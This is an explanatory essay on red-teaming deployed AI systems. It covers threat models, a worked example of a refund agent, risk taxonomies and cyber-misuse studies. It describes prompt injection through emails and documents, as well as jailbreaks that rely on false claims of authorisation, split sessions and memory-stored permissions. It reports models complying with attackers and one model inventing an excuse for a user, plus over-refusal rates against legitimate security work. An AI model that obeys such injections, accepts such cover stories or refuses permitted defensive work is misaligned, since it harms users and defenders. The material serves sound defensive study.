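# Red-teaming deployed AI systems: malicious users, input and output safeguards, and the limits of testing

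## What a deployed AI system is and what it means to red-team one

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it with its owner's permission to find out how it fails and how much effort it takes to make it fail. The red team acts like a hostile user or an outside criminal, then reports what worked so that the owner can fix the weaknesses. Large AI developers red-team a product before releasing it and often continue afterwards, using their own staff, outside specialists and other AI models as attackers.

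Red-teaming a deployed AI system usually means testing more than a model. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines a model as the trained artefact, a neural network with its architecture and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as one or more models plus the data, hardware, software and interfaces that make them usable. A deployed system is all of this as real users meet it, including the instructions, filters, tools, stored data, accounts and monitoring around the model.

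### One request, from login to log file

In a hypothetical example, a company gives its office staff an assistant that runs on a commercial language model and can open the user's email and files and send messages. An employee asks it to summarise the report that a supplier emailed yesterday and send the summary to her team.

Before the model receives any of this, the system checks who has logged in, which files that person may open, and whether the account has a history of abuse. The results can affect the reply, so two people can send the same message to the same model and get different answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and the company planned to open the model's most advanced security work to a small group of testers first.

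The system then joins the request to its standing instructions, which the company wrote and the employee normally never sees. Here the company has told the assistant to keep salary data private and to ask before sending anything outside the firm. An input filter, a classifier separate from the model, checks the request for signs of misuse. If the filter flags the request, the system blocks it.

Otherwise the model runs, and either refuses or starts work. It cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured line that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The supplier's report is now in the same stream of text as the company's instructions and the employee's request. The model writes its summary and a second tool call to send it. An output filter checks what the model has produced before anyone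 receives it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor on the company's image generator that blocks generation if the input text or images violate its policy, and that also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

Finally, the system logs the request, the tool calls and the filter results, and people or programs later search these logs for abuse that the system didn't stop at the time. The order of these steps varies between products, and many products repeat some of them at every tool call.

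Suppose the employee instead wants working code to break into a competitor's network. The model refuses, and she rewords the request until it complies. The wording that succeeds is a jailbreak, an input that gets a user help the system's safeguards are meant to withhold. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse, including the model's trained refusals, both filters, the account check and the monitoring of logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* limits the term to technical interventions by developers, which would probably exclude a human reviewer who closes an account.

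In a prompt injection, the attacker may be someone other than the employee. For example, someone at the supplier could add an instruction to the report for the assistant to forward recent contracts to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it has treated text as an instruction even though the writer had no authority to give one. This injection is indirect because it arrives in a document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, also covers "direct" injection, in which a user tries to override the higher-ranking instructions of the system or its developer. Closing the user's account may be a reasonable response to a jailbreak, but in the supplier example the user is the victim.

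The threat model determines which of these attacks a tester should try. It describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they want and how much they can spend. In one threat model for the office assistant, the attacker is a dismissed employee whose login works for another week and who wants the client list. In another, the attacker is a fraudster who has no login and can only send email to the staff. A tester who spends a month typing hostile prompts into the chat box will not learn what the fraudster can do, because the fraudster can reach the assistant only through email. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025), who drew on Microsoft's tests of more than 100 generative AI products, break a threat model into the system, the actor, the actor's techniques, the weakness those techniques exploit and the resulting impact.

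### Why a test of the bare model says little about the whole

Developers often test a model without the other layers of the deployed system, which is reasonable because the better the model behaves alone, the less those layers have to catch. But the result describes only part of what a user meets. OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the production safeguards, and warned that the figures cover "one layer of robustness" in a larger stack.

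The other parts of a deployed system can make it much safer than the model alone. In another set of tests, OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, browsing and sales software, gave them ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unapproved purchases. It ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which contains instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user.

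| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Testing only the bare GPT-5.6 Sol would have overestimated its rate of unauthorised transactions about fivefold. Testers can't apply a standard correction, because the same policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's. Most of these cases were potential accidents rather than attacks by a malicious user, so the results aren't direct evidence about jailbreaks, but they do show how much a few added instructions can change a model's behaviour.

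Testing components separately can also understate the risk. A model that follows instructions it finds in documents is fairly harmless if it can only write summaries, and a tool that sends email is harmless by itself. But if the model can use the tool, instructions in the supplier's report can cause it to leak contracts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Some weaknesses have nothing to do with the model. Kumar and colleagues report a case study of an ordinary software flaw in an AI application, which prompting a bare model would not have exposed.

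If red teams tested only the released product, they would find its problems after the public already had access. Ahmad and colleagues compare the kinds of access that OpenAI gives to outside testers. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do while there is still time to act on it, but reveals little about the product's safety. A later version with filters is closer to the product, though it may still lack the enforcement and the detection and response that operate in the live service. Only the released product has all of these safeguards. Testing at several stages is the obvious compromise, though some of the most realistic evidence still arrives after launch.

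### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and penetration tests

A fixed benchmark is a set list of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. It is easy to repeat and good for comparing one version with the next, but it is limited as a security test because the list does not change when the target does. One OpenAI benchmark uses prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Those earlier models do badly on it, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were aimed at them. In a separate test, the attackers could read Astra's replies and adjust their approach over several turns. That is much closer to red-teaming, where attackers use what they learn from a failed attempt in the next one. Each method can contribute to the other, and Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns the findings of human red teams into automated evaluations. But one of Kumar and colleagues'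 eight lessons is that AI red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking", and a developer who reports a benchmark score as red-teaming has probably left out the search for new failures.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it doesn't refuse or hold back answers. Refusals can hide that ability, so evaluators correct for them. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical, unwritten knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90% when the company counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success. That was above the company's expert baseline of 80%. Someone testing safeguards would count the same refusals as the safeguard working. A model can therefore look alarming in a capability evaluation and still resist attacks well in a red-team exercise.

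Red-teaming an AI system most closely resembles a conventional penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a computer system, usually within an agreed scope and with the owner's staff forewarned. Red-teaming in computer security starts from the adversary instead. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes it as modelling an attacker and mapping a system's vulnerabilities from that attacker's point of view. According to Sinha and colleagues, common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a badly set access control, that can often be fixed with a small change to the code. Many well-known weaknesses of AI models, however, have no known fix. AI systems may also harm people outside the organisation that owns them, whereas penetration testers mainly look for harm to the organisation itself.

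AI and cybersecurity red teams have worked separately. Sinha and colleagues used an earlier review of both literatures to compare 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting its conventional software. Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming. Others would keep separate disclosure centres and bug-bounty schemes for AI, because they think the technology is fundamentally different and that borrowed structures could hold it back. The first view seems to me clearly stronger, at least for testing deployed systems, because the fraudster who emails the office assistant does not care whether he gets in through the model or the mail server.

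### Where the practice came from

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" to do similar work.

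Two papers from 2022 are the usual starting point for red-teaming language models. At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers to attack chat models and published 38,961 of the attacks. At DeepMind, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. In their review of early exercises, Feffer and colleagues point out gaps in both approaches. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful output was easy to get, and a classifier trained on existing examples of offensive dialogue covers only certain kinds of offence.

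ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI red-teaming a matter of public policy. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined red-teaming as organised testing to find an AI system's weak points, often in a controlled setting and together with its developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues gave nearly the same working definition that July.

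### A term without an agreed meaning

That definition leaves most of the practical questions open, as Feffer and colleagues complained, including which flaws to look for, who should look for them, with what resources, and what happens to the findings. They examined six exercises, by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic (twice) and the organisers at DEF CON, and found that they differed on nearly every point. Some consisted of a single round of attacks, and others ran in repeated rounds. Some had a precise target, such as risks to national security, but more of them looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Feffer and colleagues worried that a company could satisfy regulators just by saying it had red-teamed its system.

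In December 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and industry. CSET (2025) reports that the definition of red-teaming is "fuzzier" in AI than in cybersecurity. Participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners now use the word for safety testing in which nobody plays an adversary. Red-teaming was especially hard to distinguish from capability elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do, and many people use the two terms interchangeably. Red-teaming also serves different purposes, since a company selling a chatbot may want to prevent false or banned content, while a national security agency may care only about society-wide harm.

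Later documents still disagree about what red-teaming is. Majumdar and colleagues want a far broader critical-thinking exercise that begins before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places red-teaming under verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. That is a narrower job, since an attacker may well find a harm that the specification never mentioned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that parties also often disagree about who should be on the team and how severe an output must be to count as worrying evidence. In April 2025, international standards bodies registered a project for a technical specification on AI red-teaming, whose planned scope includes definitions (ISO/IEC, 2025).

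I doubt a standard would end the argument, because the broad and narrow definitions of red-teaming serve different people. For a deployed system with real attackers, the security definition is the useful one, in which someone plays a specified adversary and tries to make the system fail. When a company says it has "red-teamed" a product, readers should still ask which version the testers attacked, which adversary they played, and how long they spent.

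### White hats and black hats

Security people call an authorised or defensive hacker a white hat and a malicious one a black hat. A red-teamer is a white hat who imitates a black hat. Both may type exactly the same things, but the red-teamer has permission. Someone can also mean well without having permission, such as a hobbyist who probes a company's chatbot uninvited and reports a flaw.

The terms "white-hat" and "black-hat" also apply to users of AI systems. If someone asks the office assistant how attackers exploit a particular flaw in a mail server, they may be a white-hat user protecting their company's server or a black-hat user trying to break into another one. This request is dual-use, and both users may word it identically. The system has to respond based on the wording, the conversation so far and whatever the account record shows. A refusal hinders the defender, as OpenAI acknowledged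 when it warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work.

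## What the test should cover: attackers, inputs and harms

A threat model describes one attacker, and most deployed systems face several. Before testing starts, the red team and the system's owner agree on a scope: which attackers to imitate, which inputs to attack through, and which harms to try to cause. Writing these down as three lists makes it easier to see afterwards what nobody tested.

### The three lists

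Attackers differ in skill, patience and access to the system. A curious user tries a few odd requests and soon gives up. A determined novice has little skill but has a goal, and will spend several evenings copying tricks from forums. An expert can invent attacks and write software to run them, and an organised group adds money, stolen identities and hundreds of accounts. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, can already change part of the system. A third party never logs in, and can only leave text or files where the system will read them.

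Spending most of the budget on simulating expert attackers would be a mistake. Bullwinkel and colleagues reviewed Microsoft's own tests in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They noted that most models were easy to jailbreak, and thought this explained why real attackers seldom use elaborate methods.

The inputs are everything that can reach the model. Users supply text, conversation history, files, images and audio. Retrieved pages and tool results arrive while the system works. Memory, feedback and training data outlast the conversation, so an attack planted in them can take effect weeks later. Any of these inputs can carry an attack, because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, compares this to the flaw behind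 decades of attacks on databases. Training data is the input teams most easily forget. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The test should cover help with dangerous activities, data leaks, unauthorised actions, and harm to other users, such as wrong advice or a service too overloaded to answer them. As with the office assistant, how much damage an attack can do depends heavily on which tools the system can use.

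Six attackers, ten inputs and four harms make 240 combinations. No team will test them all, and many don't apply to a given product.

### A worked example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that answers chat messages and reads the support mailbox. The agent can look up orders, read the shop's help pages and examine photos of damaged goods. It issues refunds of up to £100 by itself and asks an employee to approve anything larger. It also keeps short notes on each customer. The shop rents the model from a supplier, doesn't train it, and has no telephone line.

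Each cell below gives the most promising input for one attacker and one harm, followed by scores from 1 to 3 for likelihood and damage. Emails count as tool results because the agent opens the mailbox with a tool. The scores are guesses for an invented company. A real shop would start from its fraud records.

| Attacker | Dangerous help | Data leak | Unauthorised action | Harm to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
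| Curious user | Typed text, 3 × 1 | Typed text, 2 × 1 | Typed text, 2 × 1 | Typed text, 1 × 1 |
| Determined novice | Typed text, 1 × 1 | Conversation history, 2 × 2 | Images, 3 × 2 | Typed text, 1 × 2 |
| Expert | Files, 1 × 1 | Files, 2 × 3 | Files, 2 × 2 | Memory, 1 × 3 |
| Organised group | Typed text, 1 × 1 | Conversation history, 2 × 3 | Images, 3 × 3 | Typed text, 2 × 2 |
| Insider | Retrieved pages, 1 × 1 | Tool results, 1 × 3 | Retrieved pages, 1 × 3 | Retrieved pages, 1 × 3 |
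| Third party | Tool results, 1 × 1 | Tool results, 3 × 3 | Tool results, 2 × 2 | Tool results, 2 × 2 |

Two cells score 9. In one, a fraud ring sends faked photographs of broken goods from many accounts and keeps each claim under the approval limit. Five hundred accounts claiming £90 each would take £45,000 without any employee seeing a request. Testing a single fake photograph would miss most of this problem, so the team should also check whether anything in the system detects the total claimed across accounts.

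In the other, a stranger emails the support address and tries to make the agent reveal customers' details. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that could let a crafted email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The stranger scores lower for unauthorised refunds because refunds normally go to the card that paid.

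The next three cells each score 6: the novice with a faked photograph, and data leaks to the expert and to the organised group. Below 6, multiplying the scores becomes misleading. A curious user who gets a rude poem out of the agent scores 3, and so does an insider who rewrites the refund policy on a help page, though the altered policy would do the shop more damage. A sensible correction is to test every cell with a damage score of 3 at least once, however unlikely the attack looks.

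The shop can leave out audio, because the agent doesn't accept any. It can also leave out feedback and training data, because it doesn't train models or pass customer ratings to anyone who does. These exclusions remove 72 of the 240 combinations. The supplier's training data is still a risk, but the shop can't test it, so it should ask the supplier for evidence. If the shop later fine-tunes or downloads a model, it should add poisoning back to the scope.

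The shop can also skip most of the dangerous-help column. Someone who wants help with malware has better places to ask than a shop's refund chatbot, and the model's developer should already have tested for it. A small sample is still worth running, because a dangerous answer under the shop's logo would be embarrassing. A company that sells laboratory chemicals should test the whole column.

The team should record what it leaves out of the test, why, and what change would bring it back in. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends repeating the exercise whenever an application's structure changes. It also recommends test prompts that fit the application's business, since a banking chatbot's score on unrelated prompts can mislead. Feffer and colleagues compiled a bank of questions for planning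 a red-team exercise, which teams can use if they would rather not start from a blank table.

### Checking the table against NIST, OWASP and ATLAS

A team that writes its own table will leave things out, and three public schemes help find the gaps. The schemes share vocabulary but overlap less than a reader might expect from it.

NIST's taxonomy, now in its March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. The attacker may want to disrupt a service, make it produce wrong results, extract private information, or get around restrictions on its use. The attacker may control queries, outside resources such as web pages, training data, or the model itself. The taxonomy leaves out failures that need no attacker, such as inaccuracy. It also doesn't sort misuse by subject, on the reasoning that similar techniques defeat restrictions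 of many kinds. For the shop, it is mainly useful for showing how little the table contains about disruption.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition of its Top 10 risks for applications built on language models in August 2026. OWASP (2026) based the ranking on expert opinion and thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection came first again, although it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says the count is low because companies work hard to stop injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if experts overrated the threat. Third place, up from sixth, went to "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than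 its job needs. The evidence for this ranking is firmer. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described excessive agency as the risk on which experts and incident records agree most clearly.

Unlike NIST, OWASP includes misinformation, whether or not anyone caused it deliberately. It also keeps a separate list for agents, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Entries reproduced in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* include hijacked goals, poisoned memory and the exploitation of people's trust in an agent. The refund agent needs to be tested against both lists, since Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the first as covering a model that is one component of an application and the second as covering a model that acts, with tools and memory.

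MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that helps testers describe an attack as a series of steps. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed it from a threat matrix it drew up in 2020 with Microsoft and 11 other organisations, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). ATLAS doesn't rank risks, so it suits a team that has already chosen its targets and wants to report its work in standard terms. OWASP's 2026 list cross-references both NIST and ATLAS, which makes it the easiest starting point for a small team. None of the three covers a risk as specific as the shop's £100 limit encouraging claims for £90.

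### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

The review by Bullwinkel and colleagues covered 80 operations on 100 products since 2021. Applications and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three-quarters of the products were therefore built around a model.

The first of the review's eight lessons is to begin with what the system can do and where people will use it. The second is that simple attacks are often enough, and that attacks on the whole system tend to work better than attacks on the model alone. The third is that red-teaming is different from benchmarking. The fourth is that automation helps testers cover more ground, and the fifth is that people are still needed to judge specialised answers, cultural differences and emotional harm. The remaining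 lessons are that social harms such as bias are common and hard to measure, that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones, and that the work is never complete.

Two of the case studies should change how a team fills in its table. In one, which involved no attacker, testers asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying either person's sex, produced 50 images per prompt and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues thought harmful content was probably worse when it reached an innocent user than when it reached someone trying to obtain it, which is a good argument for adding a row for ordinary users. In the other, an outdated component in a video-processing application let a crafted file reach internal resources, a flaw that a team would miss if it tested the "files" input only for hidden instructions.

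Since that review, agents have become a much larger part of the problem. Microsoft's first taxonomy of agent failures, in April 2025, consisted largely of predictions. The company revised it in June 2026 after a year of attacking deployed agents, and Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven categories:

- compromised plugins and other outside components
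- goals that an attacker quietly redirects
- agents that trust other agents' false claims of authority
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen
- early inputs that distort the rest of a session
- abuse of the protocols that connect models to tools
- disclosure of the system's internal design

Getting past human approval, the failure that testers exploited most consistently, was already in the first version. Testers sometimes wore approvers down with requests or split an action into steps, none of which clearly needed review. For the shop, this means the test should also cover the employee who approves large refunds. Microsoft describes frequencies only in words, such as "very high", so the finding shows where one experienced team kept succeeding but doesn't give a probability that others could put in a table.

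Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* introduced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, on the grounds that no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing needs. The alliance gives money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and recruits specialists to join particular tests. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a $25,000 gift to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount. If every laboratory received that much, the total would be $450,000, which is little for a company of Microsoft's size. The gifts carry no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence. But it also means the laboratories don't have to test Microsoft products, so any direct improvement in coverage will have to come from the specialists.

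### Rules of engagement and access

Once the scope is settled, the team needs written rules of engagement that set out what testers may do and when they must stop. For the refund agent, the shop, the model supplier and the payment company should all give permission, because an attack may affect all three. Testers should use invented customers and dummy cards. If a real customer's details appear, they should stop, keep only the evidence they need and call a named person. The rules should also state whether the employees who approve refunds will be told about the test. Telling them makes the exercise safer but nearly useless as a test of their attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers who see a lot of disturbing output need to be able to step away and get support.

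How much testers should know about the system is more contentious. A criminal may have months to study it and the red team perhaps two weeks, so giving testers only what a stranger would have is less realistic than it looks. Microsoft's results support telling them more. Many of its most damaging attacks depended on details of the agent's design, which testers could often get by asking the agent. Starting with the agent's instructions and list of tools is therefore less of an unfair advantage than it might seem. One tester can still start without this information to find out how much the agent reveals.

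Testers also need records of every tool call, a way to reset the agent's memory between attempts, and several accounts of different ages. At first, the owner should exempt those accounts from automatic bans, or the testers will spend their time opening new ones. The testers should then repeat the successful attacks with bans switched on, since a real attacker would face them.

### Why each configuration needs its own test

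Users can often reach the same model by several routes, and a test result from one route may not hold on another. In its own app, the developer writes the standing instructions and runs the filters and account checks, whereas customers who use the API write the instructions themselves. According to Vassilev and colleagues, API access also varies in how much control callers have over the model's output settings and whether they can see the probabilities behind its answers. Both the control and the probabilities can help an attacker. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, which gives an attacker some control over the model itself.

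A cloud reseller may offer a different version of the model, with different filters and its own staff watching for abuse. If the developer bans someone, the reseller may not know. A trusted tier has looser safeguards because many of its users make dual-use requests for good reasons. Testers of this tier should check what a thief could do with a trusted user's password, and whether permission for one kind of work also gives access to others.

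The refund shop may well rent its model from a reseller, but the developer's published safety results describe the developer's own app. Repeating the full test on every route to the model would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to test the five highest-scoring cells on every route and the rest on just one, as long as the report lists the route used for each result.

### What European law requires

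Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing aimed at finding and reducing those risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 is one way for providers to show that they comply. Under the code, they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

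This duty concerns models, and the refund shop only rents one. Its supplier could meet Article 55 without anyone checking whether a stranger's email could make the agent reveal a customer's address. The Act has separate rules on resistance to attack for high-risk systems, but these cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, not refunds. The shop's clearest European duty comes from Article 32 of the older General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate to the risk, a process for regularly testing their security measures. Article 32 doesn't mention red-teaming, but there is a strong case for red-teaming an agent that reads strangers' emails and can open customer records.

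## Telling defenders from attackers: white-hat and black-hat requests

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. A system that receives such requests will sometimes help an attacker and sometimes refuse a defender. A red team that checks only whether the system helps attackers will give a perfect score to a system that refuses everything.

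### What a system can know about the person asking

The user's words are the easiest evidence to read, but they are also the easiest to fake. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three leading models received two versions of a request to search cloud storage for files containing passwords, download them and erase the logs. The versions differed only in their preamble, but all three models refused one and complied with the other.

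Linder and colleagues would rate a request by its technical content rather than its stated purpose. They ask how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Scanning a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack, writing an exploit for each flaw contributes a lot, and finding targets online and running the exploits against them completes nearly all of the attack.

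Rating the content is sound, but a user's stated purpose is sometimes good evidence too. A system should believe a user who announces a malicious purpose, because attackers have little reason to confess. A claim of permission is almost no evidence of good intent, because defenders and attackers both make it.

The target is better evidence when the system can check who controls it. For instance, a user can prove control of a website by placing a file on it, but nothing in source code proves who owns it. The conversation may show the user's purpose, since a defender usually asks for a patch next and an attacker for a way to break in. The account's history is harder to fake because it takes time to build, though criminals can steal old accounts. Verified identity is the hardest to fake, but it shows only who the user is, and an employee of an honest company can still misuse a tool.

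### What attackers type

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs from malicious users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The users had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that most of the time the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Many users said they owned the equipment. Others described the job as a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers attack practice systems, or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays for reports of flaws. Some split a job across several sessions, and at least one stored a blanket authorisation in the assistant's memory so that every new session began with it.

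Several models became suspicious, but too late or not for long. One user said they were stress-testing the protection on a home network. The model built the attack software and began to object only afterwards, probably because so many devices were connecting to the software. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In another case, a model correctly warned a bulk mailer that the recipients had never signed up for his service. When he replied that they were former members of his own site, the model dropped its objection and even invented an innocent explanation for dataset names that contradicted him.

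The same user could also get different treatment from one conversation to the next. When a Portuguese-speaking tester asked for help running an exploit against a live website, the model required written authorisation before helping. In other conversations, a short claim to own the site was enough to start active attacks on passwords.

Some of the logs appear to come from honest people. One researcher's instruction file listed the systems that a bug-bounty programme allowed him to test, those it ruled out and the payment for each kind of flaw. The model helped him document more than 40 findings. Such a file is much better evidence than "I'm allowed to do this", but a criminal could write one too. Even when reading the logs afterwards, Talos often couldn't tell whether a tester had a client or had made one up.

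These attackers carelessly left their files exposed, and more careful ones may work differently. Talos gives no overall refusal rate, and the logs probably make safeguards look weaker than they are, because anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find. Still, the study shows that plain lies worked repeatedly on several companies' products, which is reason enough for testers to try them before more elaborate attacks.

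### What the AI companies can see

AI companies see the prompts and accounts on their own services, but usually not what users do with the answers.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, sorts a year of real misuse cases using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattackers' techniques. Its results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, shows how dangerous they are. It may therefore be a mistake to scrutinise an account less because its prompts look amateurish. In the best-known Anthropic case, which the company disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

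Google saw a suspected China-linked actor use its Gemini model at several stages of one intrusion campaign, from researching targets to extracting data. It also saw a group it calls UNC2814 tell Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while looking for flaws in devices such as TP-Link routers. This is close to what Talos found on the attackers' own machines, which makes both accounts more credible. Google's conclusions are less certain when it looks beyond its own service, because inferring AI's help from a finished exploit is much harder than reading the prompts. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, reports the first case in which Google caught a criminal using a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes AI helped to develop.

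A company has limited information even about how its own models are used. OpenAI warns in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through other firms' platforms. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no company can monitor it once it runs on someone else's computer. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted 75 new models without guardrails on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. Many of these models may have hardly any users.

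### Scoring the request and the response separately

Oathout and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. Their method gives each conversation two scores. Graders first rate how harmful the request is, which Scale calls its posture. They see only the prompt at this stage, because a dangerous reply would make an ambiguous prompt look malicious and a harmless one would make it look innocent.

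The graders then rate "capability uplift", or how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one given working code only has to find a target.

Together, the scores set the severity of the finding. The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to provide before it fails. Scale records a medium finding if the model provides a working scanner to a user who asked to check their own code, and a critical finding if the user named a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a tool count as a tool. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester.

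The method separates two things that a simple refusal rate combines, and it can count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. But the posture score still depends on what the user writes. An attacker who claims to own the code will get a lower score than one who names the victim, and Talos found that attackers do claim ownership. The resulting severity is a fair judgement of the model, since the request did not reveal the lie, but it may understate the harm.

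In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, each a single message written by a person, and used a language model to judge the replies. The leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Scale's commercial interest in showing that models need testing wouldn't explain such a large gap between models given the same prompts. The single-message format is a more serious limitation because we can learn little from it about the long coding sessions in Talos's logs, and Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing models as coding agents. The prompts also covered only misuse, so a model could reach 1% by refusing almost any question about security.

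In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They divided each of 430 tasks based on vulnerable software into three jobs: explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept that triggers it, and writing an exploit that uses it for an attacker's purpose. They counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as unsafe. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would take less work to turn into a weapon. Ratings of 1 and 2 counted as safe.

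None of the ten models was good at both helping with safe requests and refusing unsafe ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some unsafe requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused. On tasks with an automatic check, they succeeded at 62–68% of safe requests and 59–64% of unsafe ones.

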